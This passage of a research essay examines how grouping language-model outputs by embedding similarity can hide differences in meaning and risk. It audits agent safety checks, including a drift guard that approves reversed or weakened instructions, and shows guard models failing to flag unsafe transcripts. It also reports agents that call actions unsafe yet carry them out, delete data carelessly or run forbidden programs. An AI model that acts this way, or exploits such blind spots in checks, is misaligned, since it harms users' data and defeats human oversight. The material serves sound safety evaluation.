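The best option on the list is at least as good as y, so it is at most Lr worse than the best option in the pool. The same bound holds for each of several people if L is large enough for all of them.

The value of r depends on the grouping algorithm. With greedy seeding at a threshold t, r = √(2(1 − t)) if the program shows each group's seed, so r is 0.63 at t = 0.8. If the program instead shows another member of the group, such as the one with the highest quality score, a removed option can be as far as 1.2 from it. Single linkage sets no comparable limit, because chaining can put distant options in the same group.

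The reversed instruction sets a minimum for L. A similarity of 0.9608 corresponds to a distance of √(2 × 0.0392), or 0.28. For a patient who would have a fatal reaction to the study drug, withholding it might be worth 1 and administering it 0. L must then be at least 1/0.28, or about 3.6. The table gives the resulting bound at different thresholds.

| Similarity threshold | r | Largest possible loss, Lr |
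|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 2.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 0.9996 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the bound limits the reader's loss to 2.26 on a scale of length 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound at this threshold would still exceed 1 in a lower-stakes example where the value gap between the two instructions was only 0.45. With a gap of 1, keeping the possible loss to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 0.9996, which would remove little except near-copies.

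At a threshold of 0.8, the loss is guaranteed to stay within 0.1 only if L is at most 0.16. With that L, even two texts with perpendicular embeddings, at a distance of 1.41, could differ in value by at most 0.22. The guarantee is therefore useful at this threshold only when the choice between texts matters little anyway.

This weak bound describes the worst case, and a single pair of texts determined L, so it doesn't show that grouping at 0.8 usually loses much. A designer could instead allow some exceptions to the condition. If the best option and its replacement satisfy it with probability 1 − δ, the expected loss is at most Lr + δ. With L = 0.2, r = 0.63 and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.18. Estimating δ would require comparing the value of removed options, especially good ones, with the value of those shown in their place.

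The derivation doesn't require embeddings. If the distance between two options is the difference in their values, then L is 1, r is ε, and the guarantee is the tolerant form of decision equivalence. Other distances fall between this one and embedding distance. In the example of plans A, B and C and the person who may need an old log, with the invented similarities and values, L must be at least 1.43 for embedding distance, and grouping at a similarity of 0.8 gives a bound of 0.90. For a distance based on which states the plans pass through, L must be at least 1.05, and merging plans at a distance of 0.4 or less gives a bound of 0.42. The state distance gives a tighter bound here because it takes the backup into account.

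### Similarity as a utility function

Some researchers treat the similarity between texts as a utility function, the decision-theory term for a numerical measure of value. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, write S(y′, y; I) for the utility of answering request I with output y′ when y is a correct response. Since the correct response is unknown, an established method called minimum Bayes risk decoding samples possible ones from the language model. It then chooses the candidate with the highest average S across these samples.

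Mutual entailment is the special case where S is 1 if two answers entail each other and 0 otherwise. An answer's average utility is then the total probability of its group. In the earlier example, the two wordings of "Paris" had a combined probability of 0.9, so each has an average utility of 0.9.

Wang and Holmes argue that entailment can be the wrong choice of S. Suppose a model is certain of an answer and supports it with one of ten independent facts, chosen at random. The outputs don't entail one another, so they form ten groups and have a semantic entropy of 2.30, as if the model had ten equally likely answers. A measure that compares only the final answers would find no uncertainty. In their experiments on factual questions, they had GPT-4o mini rate whether two outputs were consistent as answers to the question. The average utility computed from these ratings generally predicted the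 actual utility better than the model's stated confidence did. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

The choice of S changes how the server plans compare. The table shows each plan's average utility under four measures for the administrator's pool (nine A, six B, three C and two D). It uses the invented similarities for cosine and assumes the one-week wait for a new disk.

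| Measure of similarity | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Mutual entailment | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Same answer to "Is there more space today?" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Same answer to "Can we read an old log next month?" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Plan A always ranks first or ties for first, but Plan B ranges from nearly as good to clearly last. A designer who uses cosine similarity is in effect treating the missing backup as a loss of 0.04. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the best output can depend on the utility function, which is often hard to define. When the right assumption is unclear, such as which teaching strategy a tutor should use, the paper averages utility over the possibilities instead of choosing one. A program could average over possible readers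 in the same way, but this might hide differences that cancel out.

Similarity is a more natural utility for factual questions than for plans. A factual question has a correct answer, and if the model is reliable, agreement with its other outputs is some evidence that an answer is right. A request for a plan may have many good responses, and the most common one may not suit the reader. Suppose that 18 of the 20 plans had been of kind B, one of kind A and one of kind C. Under the measure based on reading an old log, B would score 0.90 and A only 0.10, because most of the sampled plans, like B, leave no log to read. The program would recommend deleting the logs without a backup, even though its designer chose the measure with recovery in mind.

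## Does embedding distance follow meaning or wording?

Grouping outputs by embedding distance relies on the premise that outputs with close embeddings have similar content. This premise is less safe for instructions, because changing a word or two can reverse an instruction, while paraphrasing it faithfully can change most of its words. "Do not delete the old logs" contains every word of "Delete the old logs" but means the opposite. "Remove log files from earlier months" asks for the same thing as "Delete the old logs" but shares none of its words. If an encoder's embeddings mostly reflect wording, the first pair will be close together and the second far apart, so a program that groups by distance will wrongly merge the first pair and wrongly separate the second.

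In August 2026, Frias audited agent software for this problem. Agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools, and the software around them often includes a check that compares the cosine similarity of two texts with a fixed threshold. A keyword search found 36 candidate checks. Of the 11 that Frias read, nine used a fixed threshold, between 0.30 and 0.95. The audit covers four components in detail, including two from LlamaIndex and LangChain, which are libraries for building agents.

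| Component | Question it has to settle | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in a production system | Is this rewrite still the same instruction? | 0.60 |
| LlamaIndex answer grader | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 |
| LangChain redundancy filter | Is this document redundant? | 0.95 |
| Semantic cache | Can an earlier answer be reused? | 0.80 |

The redundancy filter does the same job as a program that removes duplicates from a pool. The drift guard does a similar job. If it approves a reversed instruction, it makes a merge error by treating two different instructions as the same.

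### Separating wording from meaning

The natural way to test such a check is to write reversals and faithful restatements and see whether the restatements score higher. Frias measured lexical overlap as the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Reversals written in the natural way averaged an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements averaged about 0.06. When the test set contained only those two kinds of pair, every reversal was more similar to its original than any restatement was in 13 of 18 tests, giving an AUROC of exactly 0 for telling restatements from reversals. The AUROC was at most 0.04 in the other five tests.

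That result can't show whether the encoders miss the change in meaning or just react more strongly to the change in wording. Frias therefore built a two-by-two design that varies the decision and the wording separately. The table illustrates the design with invented variants of "Delete the old logs" and gives their lexical overlap in brackets.

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Delete the outdated logs (0.60) | Remove log files from earlier months (0) |
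| Opposite decision | Do not delete the old logs (0.67) | Keep every record we have (0) |

The real test set has 80 pairs, built from 20 original texts with four variants each. Ten of the texts test whether two hypotheses are judged distinct, and ten test whether a rewrite is judged to keep a constraint. Frias matched same-decision and opposite-decision pairs on overlap without running any encoder, then tested nine configurations of seven encoders.

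All nine encoders separated high-overlap pairs from low-overlap pairs almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 1.000. This is partly because the two columns differ widely in overlap. When the gap was narrow, the AUROCs fell to between 0.62 and 0.93. Among pairs with similar overlap, the encoders were much worse at separating the same decision from the opposite one, with AUROCs of 0.440 to 0.815 and a median of about 0.73 for each task. The production system's encoder scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, no better than chance.

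Embeddings from the better encoders did reflect meaning. The two strongest, bge and mxbai, distinguished complete reversals from paraphrases with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 when both had a wording overlap of about 0.72. With wording matched, reversing a text moved its embedding further than paraphrasing it in 29 of 36 comparisons. Without matching, reversing it moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons, but differences in overlap explained this. So the common claim that embeddings can't represent negation is too strong, and test sets written without matching the wording exaggerate the failure.

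The unmatched result still matters for grouping because the outputs in a pool aren't matched for wording. Two plans to back up and delete the logs may share few words, while a plan that omits the backup may share nearly all its words with one of them. The best cosine-similarity threshold also differed between pairs with high and low word overlap, typically by about 0.26 (range 0.11 to 0.56), so no single threshold is best for both.

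### How the shipped thresholds performed

Frias next applied five thresholds found in real software (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) to the balanced test set and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of same-decision pairs accepted and the share of opposite-decision pairs rejected. A check that accepts every pair scores 0.5. The 90 results (five thresholds, nine configurations and two tasks) ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

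The library components did no better at their default settings. In 20% to 90% of cases, the redundancy filter dropped the text that disagreed. In a pool of plans, that would remove the one dissenting plan, and the reader wouldn't know it had existed. The answer grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers. None of the four components' test suites included two texts with similar wording but different decisions, which probably explains why the developers hadn't noticed the problem.

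Frias tested the drift guard on two sets of edits, 56 in total, that break an instruction's meaning. A separate session with no access to the first set or the code produced the second set. The guard caught none of the 56. It even approved the change from "withhold" to "administer the study drug", the pair at 0.9608 that set the minimum for L in the worst-case bound.

The guard's score of zero out of 56 is less informative than it sounds, because the edits had similarities of 0.832 to 0.9997 and a threshold of 0.60 could not have caught any of them. The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites. A stricter threshold would have caught some edits, but none gave a balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias chose it using the test data. The faithful rewrites (0.869 to 0.993) fell in the same range as the harmful edits. The closest edit, at 0.9997, would have passed even the 0.9996 threshold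 that the worst-case bound required.

The next table breaks the result down by type of edit. The AUROC is the chance that a harmful edit is less similar to the original than a faithful rewrite is.

| Type of edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening an obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changing a quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negating the instruction | 0.433 | 0.442 |
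| Deleting a constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The encoder did far worse on weakened obligations and changed quantities than on negation, even though negation has the worst reputation. In the first set, every weakened instruction was closer to its original than any faithful rewrite was. A tired reader could also miss these edits. A plan that "should" verify the backup before deleting anything differs by one word from a plan that "must", and a plan that keeps logs for 9 days differs by one digit from a plan that keeps them for 90. Dropping the backup from plan A most resembles the last type, where the encoder was at chance. The figures are rough, since the two sets have only five and ten faithful rewrites.

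### Repairs that did not survive new data

Frias tested three repairs that an engineer might try first. The first replaces the encoder with mxbai, which was among the best in the balanced test. The second combines cosine similarity with lexical overlap in a small statistical model, so that the check can require higher similarity for pairs that share more words. Frias chose the settings for these two on the balanced test set, then ran them on the drift guard's two sets of edits. The third replaces the encoder with an entailment classifier. For all three, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

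| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Similarity combined with lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment classifier (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted in writing that the second repair would work, but it failed because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. In the first set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 with their originals, mostly below the harmful edits, which averaged about 0.65. In the second, the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so overlap no longer distinguished them from the harmful edits. A team that tested this repair only on its own examples would have seen a score of 0.750, then deployed it and got results close to chance.

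The entailment classifier's result is less conclusive because the 95% interval around its second score runs from 0.36 to 0.71. Frias suggests having a model judge each pair, but only for the kinds of edit the model has been shown to catch. Frias did not test this suggestion.

The audit is small. The balanced design has ten pairs per cell, one annotator supplied the labels, and the audit examined only one production system from end to end. One model wrote the texts, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions. The audit shows that these failures occur in shipped software, but its percentages aren't reliable estimates of failure rates in other pools.

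### Negation in other studies

Several groups have found the same weakness with other texts and methods. Hoche and colleagues' pairs of contradictory answers had a mean similarity of 0.91. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine encoders placed the negated copy closer to the original than a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1, and the ninth placed the two equally close.

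That example is extreme. Among all pairs that people rated 0.8 or above, the paraphrase was closer to the original than the negated copy was 77% of the time. Among pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, which are roughly equivalent but may differ in something important, the negated copy was closer 52% of the time. So a plan that says the opposite of another may well score as more similar to it than a plan that roughly matches it.

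Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, kept the size of the edit constant by inserting one word into each sentence, either "not" or an article such as "the". If embedding distance follows meaning, "not" should move the embedding further. They measured how similar each edited sentence was to its original, then how much the distributions of similarity for the two kinds of edit overlapped, from 0 (separate) to 1 (identical). The results depended heavily on the encoder and on sentence length. A Dutch encoder scored 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of skills and 0.29 on Dutch web text of all lengths. The multilingual encoder LaBSE scored 0.36 on short English sentences and 0.56 on English web text of all lengths.

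An MPNet encoder had an overlap of at least 0.95 on every dataset, as if it did not distinguish "not" from "the". That result is somewhat doubtful because Keuren and colleagues inserted words at random positions, which often makes a sentence ungrammatical, and because this encoder sometimes gave a similarity near −1 to two sentences that differed by one word. The effect of length is more believable, and it matters more here because a single "not" changes the embedding of a plan of several paragraphs much less than that of a sentence.

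Some edits change a sentence's meaning by only rearranging its words. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists, besides negation, changes in which word a modifier belongs to and in who does what to whom. "Copy the old logs and delete the new ones" and "Copy the new logs and delete the old ones" have a lexical overlap of 1, but they tell the administrator to delete different logs.

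### Numbers and units

Quantities make a good test because their true distances are known. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, gave 24 encoders short phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters" and checked whether closer quantities had closer embeddings. On average, the embeddings correctly showed which of two quantities was closer to a third 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best encoder scored 75%, and newer and larger encoders showed no clear advantage. In the two encoders that Opitz and Michail examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because both contain ".5". For bare numbers, similarity followed spelling more closely than value in 19 of the 24 encoders.

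*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests numbers within sentences. Each test item has a question, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", and two answers that differ only in the number, such as a stake of 20% and a stake of 5%. Across 13 encoders, the right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time. This test requires more than grouping does, because an encoder could represent 5% and 20% accurately, and far apart, without placing 20% nearer to a question about "over 15%".

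Deng and colleagues also put each number from 1 to 1,000 into a sentence about a shareholder's holding and compared the embeddings of sentences with neighbouring numbers. The similarities clustered near 1, while those between the numbers alone were more spread out. The surrounding text determined most of the embedding, much as sentence length did in the negation test. A similarity near 1 is reasonable for 500 and 501, but deduplicating on it would also merge the plans that free 49 GB and 50 GB, even though only one of them leaves room for the upgrade.

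### Absent and outweighed information

A harmful edit can get a high similarity score for two reasons. The encoder may have discarded the distinction, in which case nothing computed from the embeddings can recover it. Or the embeddings may still contain the distinction, but the many numbers that describe the topic outweigh it in the cosine similarity.

Lin (2026), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, gives a small example of the second case. Suppose an embedding consists of a unit vector for the content and one extra number, which is ε if the plan includes a backup and −ε if it does not. Let q be a plan with a backup, p a faithful paraphrase of q, and n a copy of q without the backup. The paraphrase shifts the content vector slightly, so that its similarity to the original content vector is ρ instead of 1. Then

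cos(q, p) − cos(q, n) = (ρ − 1 + 2ε²) / (1 + ε²)

The copy without the backup is closer to the original than the paraphrase is whenever 2ε² < 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.904 and the copy 0.923, so cosine similarity ranks the wrong one higher. Yet the last number in each embedding is enough to tell with certainty which plans include a backup. Doubling that number's weight, to ε = 0.4, changes the similarities to 0.914 for the paraphrase and 0.724 for the copy, which puts them in the right order.

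Researchers look for information that is outweighed in embedding distance by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the unchanged embeddings. Lin's project illustrates people's accounts of unusual visual experiences, so it must not confuse "I saw a pattern" with "I imagined a pattern." The test uses 672 AI-written comparisons to check whether a statement is closer to its paraphrase or to a sentence that changes one of seven such distinctions, including certainty, negation, duration and location.

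One of the encoders was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Si and colleagues used to cut 4,000 research ideas to 200. When the misleading sentence reused the statement's wording, this encoder was correct every time for negation and never for duration, motion, location or control over the experience. Probes on the same embeddings averaged 84% accuracy in recovering the seven distinctions, and probes on an MPNet encoder's embeddings averaged 94%, where chance is 50%. The average was only 64% for the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches text with images, so its embeddings may lack some of the distinctions. The probes were trained on labelled examples and had a different task, so these percentages don't measure an improvement over cosine similarity.

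*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that in models that match text with images, adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, in much the same direction for different phrases. For unit vectors, the two embeddings would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so most thresholds would treat the phrases as duplicates. Because the direction is consistent, another method of comparison could detect the negation.

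Cao used this without retraining any encoder. The method calculates how much each number in the embedding helps, on average, to place paraphrases closer than negated copies, and gives the helpful numbers more weight. On simple negations, this raised average accuracy for eight encoders from 77% to 82%, while agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one percentage point. On a harder three-option test that mixes negation with antonyms, training on 200 examples raised the average from 59% to 74%. The gain depends on having the right kind of examples, since weights learned from simple negations added only about two points on the harder test.

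Texts with distant embeddings can also carry the same information. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) made two embeddings of each sentence with the same model, one by averaging the embeddings of its tokens and one from a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In two of four models, the two embeddings were almost perpendicular, yet classifiers did about equally well with either one on many of 216 language tasks. In a third model, the embeddings were close together but classifiers performed differently with each. These results show that cosine similarity can be a poor measure of shared information, but they are weak evidence about any particular threshold because none of the four models was trained to compare sentences.

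The evidence is split on whether embeddings capture quantities. Opitz and Michail trained a probe to reweight the differences between two embeddings, but its rank correlation with true distance averaged only 0.36, against 0.33 for plain cosine similarity, which suggests the embeddings held little information about quantity to recover. Deng and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the number in each answer from its embedding, and concluded that numbers are easier to recover from the embeddings of small encoders than from those of encoders built on large language models.

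The reported figures point the other way, suggesting that the large encoders kept the numbers in the text even though cosine similarity made poor use of them. The paper reports adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalises extra variables, and every value is above 1. That can happen only when an embedding has more dimensions than there are test sentences, and a higher value then means a worse fit. If there were 300 test sentences, as the description of the data suggests, the 1.01 reported for several large encoders corresponds to an ordinary R² of roughly 0.87, and the 4.98 for MiniLM to a value below zero. The two probes also did different jobs, since one read out each number and then subtracted, while the other reweighted differences.

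If the embedding contains information about the backup but other features outweigh it, a probe or a new set of weights can recover that information with almost no extra computation per output. If the information is absent, the program has to go back to the text. Either way, someone must first know that backups matter and collect examples with and without them.

### Whether distance on a map predicts success

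Even if embedding distance followed meaning exactly, it might be a poor indicator of value. A popular method for finding ideas assumes that distance does indicate value. It embeds everything that already exists in a field, finds an empty region of the resulting map, and asks a model for an idea that belongs there. In November 2026, Aguilar Martín tested this assumption in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, using games on the Steam store, US patent applications and computer-science papers. Each map contained only items from before a cutoff date, and the test used later items. A new item's isolation is 1 minus its highest similarity to any earlier item.

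The table shows the rank correlation between isolation and success, as a range where two encoders gave different values. The controls for games include number of reviews, release year, number of owners and genre. For patents, they are filing year and field of technology.

| Measure of success | Items | Correlation | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews (games) | 6,697 | +0.11 to +0.13 | +0.10 to +0.13 |
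| Application granted (patents) | 9,477 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

More isolated games had slightly better reviews, contrary to Aguilar Martín's registered prediction, and more isolated patent applications were granted slightly less often. Both associations are weak. A rank correlation of 0.13 accounts for under 2% of the variation in ranks. The samples also leave out games with fewer than 20 reviews (most of the new ones) and applications still awaiting a decision. A patent grant is an examiner's ruling and may have little to do with how useful the invention is.

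Aguilar Martín also divided each map into 256 regions and tried to predict which would be among the fastest-growing tenth. The original measure of emptiness depended mostly on a region's size and position, so Aguilar Martín replaced it with three better ones. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, and none was reliably above chance with both encoders. A region's recent activity, the share of its items from the last two years before the cutoff, had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.92. Adding emptiness to recent activity did not detectably improve predictions for games or papers, and the result for patents was inconclusive. In games and papers, emptier regions did tend to grow somewhat more than others of similar size and recent activity, but not enough to help identify the fastest-growing ones.

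Distance from the other outputs was slightly positively related to success in one field and slightly negatively related in another, and the embeddings don't show which applies to a pool of server plans. A designer who favours outputs because they are far from the others therefore has no good reason to expect them to be better.

These tests don't show whether removing near-duplicates is safe, which depends on whether close items have similar value. Isolation measures only an item's distance from its nearest neighbour. Close items could have nearly equal value even if isolated items were no better than the rest. A direct test would check whether pairs of games with similar descriptions have closer review scores than random pairs.

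## Differences in risk and side effects

If outputs with close embeddings usually have similar value, a program can remove near-duplicates without losing much. Removal is likely to do the most harm when plans with close embeddings reach the same goal but differ in what could go wrong.

A side effect is a change that a plan makes beyond what was requested. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, call an action unsafe if it would cause or enable a "consequential side effect beyond what is required to complete the task". When the task is to free disk space, losing the old logs is a side effect of plan B. Plan A also has a side effect because it leaves a copy on the backup drive, which is harmless unless the logs contain private data.

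The risk of plan x is the average harm it may do:

R(x, w) = Σ P(h | x, w) · L(h)

The sum is over the possible harms h, L(h) is the severity of each, and w is the state of the world, such as which files are on the server and who uses them. If there is a 10% chance that someone will need an old log, and not having it would cost $1,000, plan B has a risk of $100. Plan A has a risk of $1 if its backup fails 1% of the time.

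*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) lists six properties that raise or lower the risk of an agent's action: how harmful its direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable those are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. Plans A and B differ in the last property. The team tested 20 models on scenarios edited to change one property at a time. When the edit removed the review, 52.3% of the cases in which a model had acted safely became unsafe. A plan's text may not mention these properties. For example, the server's settings can determine whether a delete command requires confirmation.

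### Four ways grouping hides a difference in risk

| How the difference gets lost | Server example |
|---|---|
| A small edit has a large effect | `rm -r old/*` empties the folder "old", but `rm -r old/ *` deletes that folder and every visible file next to it |
| A step is missing | One plan copies the logs, checks the copy and deletes the originals, and another skips the check |
| A long plan dilutes one step | Two 20-step plans match, except that one of them turns off the nightly backup |
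| A large group contains a rare variant | Three of the 20 plans in a group back up the logs, but the plan shown does not |

The two commands in the first row differ by one space. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 splits text at spaces and punctuation marks, then drops the spaces, so both commands become the same tokens. Their similarity is therefore exactly 1, and no threshold can separate them.

Security fixes in software are often small. *Lares* describes one that replaced ">=" with "==" and made one other minor change. Tools that compare compiled functions struggled to tell the repaired version from the flawed one. More generally, *VulCoCo* (2025) notes that a flawed function and its repaired version can count as copies of each other by the usual standards of code similarity, although only one is unsafe.

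A missing safety step is easy to overlook because the plan still works without it. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote workable robot plans for 99.5% and 99.3% of tasks, but scored 81.4% and 56.7% on a measure of safety. Some of the unsafe plans left out a safety check. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) classifies omitting a required safety step as a separate type of error, and detects such errors by simulating how each step changes the state of the world.

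### Risk that depends on the surroundings

Some risks depend on facts that are not in the text. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that many risks in robotics "are not contained in the plan text alone" and depend on things like where objects are and whether people are nearby. Likewise, deleting old logs may be fine on one server and illegal on another whose owner must keep records for seven years. Three benchmarks test this by pairing safe and unsafe cases.

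In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 300 pairs of situations in which an agent has the same task and earlier observations and is about to take the same action. One differing fact makes the action safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. In one pair, the action is an upload that a policy either permits or forbids. The differing facts concern authorisation, explicit rules, the action's effects, or scope and consent, with 75 pairs for each. Two annotators checked 120 pairs, and both passed 105 of them on all five criteria.

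Six models gave a verdict on each action and, separately, chose what to do next. The unsafe fact raised the share of "block" verdicts by 53 to 73 percentage points, but it lowered the share of runs in which the model took the action by only 2 to 42 points. GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59% of unsafe actions when asked for a verdict and took 98% of them when free to act. Someone who approves a risky plan therefore can't rely on the agent carrying it out to stop. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) similarly uses software to replay the same script of actions in a safe world and a risky one.

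*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) tests models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its 51 tasks have safe and unsafe twin scenes that require the same movements, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. The team fine-tuned four models on safe demonstrations only and tested them on ten pairs of scenes. The models got better at the safe tasks but also completed more of the hazardous ones, and tests with a real robot arm confirmed the problem. The instructions for the twins differ by a word or two, so here the text does give some sign of the risk.

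Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 ordinary desktop tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete, and made 45 versions with the same instructions but with extra files, settings or records that a careless agent might damage. Every version had a safe solution. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds history from other sites. The agent completed 62.2% of the versions safely and 37.8% unsafely, and did worst where it could delete or overwrite something. When a second model reviewed each action, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, but the share of safe ones did not rise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, and a current one might do better.

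### Plans for one decision share the same world

These results matter less for grouping than they might seem to, because the two halves of a *SameFact* pair would never be in the same pool. An administrator choosing among 20 plans has one server. When w is fixed, two plans with identical texts have identical risk as long as the same person or program would carry them out, so removing an exact duplicate can't hide a difference in risk.

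The state of the world determines which small differences in wording matter. The plans "clear the browsing history" and "clear the YouTube history" delete the same entries in a browser that holds only YouTube history. In the altered browser from *OSGuard*, the first plan also deletes records that the user wanted to keep. The two texts are equally similar in both cases, so a program with a fixed threshold either merges the plans in both browsers, which is an error in the altered one, or separates them in both, which is an error in the other.

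A better encoder can't solve this if the plan is its only input. Even which danger someone has in mind can change the answer. *Security Is Relative* (2026) gives the example of a function in the programming language mruby that appears twice in a security dataset, with a one-character difference. One entry is labeled "fixed" for one vulnerability, and the other is labeled "vulnerable" for a different one.

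A model that also reads the context can do better. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studied pairs of agent transcripts that had identical messages and final actions and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. Three guard models, which are trained to flag unsafe content, did no better than chance at picking out the unsafe transcript. But a simple measurement of their internal states ranked the unsafe transcript higher in up to 94% of pairs, and the same measurement on general-purpose models did so in up to 98%. The signal nearly vanished when the researchers instead edited the description of a tool the agent never called, so it was not just a reaction to the edit.

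A program could therefore compare plans together with a description of the server, or extract risk attributes from each plan before grouping.

### How a long plan dilutes one step

Many encoders compute a text's embedding by averaging the embeddings of its tokens. If a plan has n steps, its embedding is then roughly the mean of n step embeddings, and replacing step v with step v′ moves it by

(v′ − v) / n

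In a plan of 20 steps, changing one step moves the plan's embedding by only a twentieth of the change in that step.

Cosine similarity shrinks the difference further, because cosine distance depends on the square of ordinary distance. Suppose that any two steps in the plan have a similarity of s, that the new step is just as similar to the other steps, and that its similarity to the step it replaces is r. The two plans then have a similarity of

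1 − (1 − r) / (n + n(n − 1)s)

The next table uses s = 0.5 and r = 0, which is about as low as these assumptions allow. For comparison, the last column gives the similarity when someone faithfully rewords every step, assuming each new step has a similarity of 0.9 to the one it replaces.

| Steps in the plan | One step changed completely | Every step reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.933 | 0.967 |
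| 10 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

When the plan has 20 steps, the version with one changed step is closer to the original than the faithful rewording is. Any distance threshold that merges the rewording with the original therefore also merges the changed plan, even if the changed step turns off the nightly backup.

Averaging is only an approximation, because an encoder processes the whole text at once and each token's embedding depends on the others. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well it describes real encoders. They proved that if a text's embedding is an exact average, then the more its sentences differ from one another, the further it lies from their embeddings. They then used the encoder bge-large to embed 600 ten-sentence texts from scientific papers. The variety of the sentences and their distance from the text's embedding had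 a rank correlation of 0.88, which supports the averaging model. But they did not measure the effect of changing just one sentence, so the numbers in the table remain theoretical.

Long plans can also exceed the encoder's maximum input, which is 256 tokens for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 384 for all-mpnet-base-v2 (Kadadekar, 2026, *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*). A 20-step plan can easily be longer than that. The encoder ignores any text past the limit, so two plans that differ only in their last steps can have a similarity of 1.

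### Approving a plan and approving a group

Suppose a program groups 20 plans together, of which 17 delete the logs without a backup and three back them up first. Suppose also that plans of the same kind have a similarity of 0.95 and plans of different kinds 0.88. A plan without a backup then has an average similarity of 0.94 to the rest of the group, and a plan with one has 0.89. If the program shows only the most central plan, it will show one that deletes the logs without a backup, and the safer option will not appear. If it picks a plan at random, the same thing will happen 85% of the time.

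The administrator also loses a chance to notice the problem, since seeing the two kinds of plan side by side would draw attention to the backup. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in AI agents. The agents chose among three programs that returned the same output, but one of the programs also did something forbidden, such as writing outside its folder. When the harmful code was in the program's main file, making agents compare all three programs eliminated the failures. Seven models that never ran the harmful program when they had a choice ran it in 55 of 175 cases when it was the only one available.

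If the counts were reversed, so that 17 plans included a backup and three did not, the administrator would see a plan with a backup and approve it. Whether the three hidden plans could do harm would depend on what the approval covered.

| Plans in the group | Approval covers only the plan shown | Approval covers any plan in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 17 without a backup, 3 with | The old logs are lost | The old logs are lost with probability 0.85 |
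| 17 with a backup, 3 without | The old logs are safe | The old logs are lost with probability 0.15 |

The table assumes that the program shows the more common kind of plan, that backups work, and that software with approval for the whole group picks a plan at random. Under the narrower approval, grouping only removes three worse options. Under approval for the whole group, the software may skip the backup that the administrator approved. If the software reuses that approval on ten servers and picks a plan at random each time, the chance of losing the logs on at least one server is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If it prefers the fastest plan, it will probably choose one without a backup every time.

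Software can extend an approval in this way without an explicit rule about groups. For example, it might try another plan from the group when the first fails, or accept any rewrite similar enough to an approved instruction, as the drift guard in Frias's audit did.

The two kinds of approval call for different checks. Let x be the plan shown, G its group and V the value of a plan to the person choosing. If the approval covers only x, the most that the person can lose through grouping is

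max V(y) − V(x), over all y in G

If it covers the whole group, the outcome can fall short of the approved plan by as much as

V(x) − min V(y), over all y in G

In the first case, a designer has to check that the group contains nothing much better than the plan shown, and in the second, nothing much worse. The bound based on embedding distance limits both losses, but it is too loose to be useful at ordinary thresholds.

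### No direct test on sampled plans

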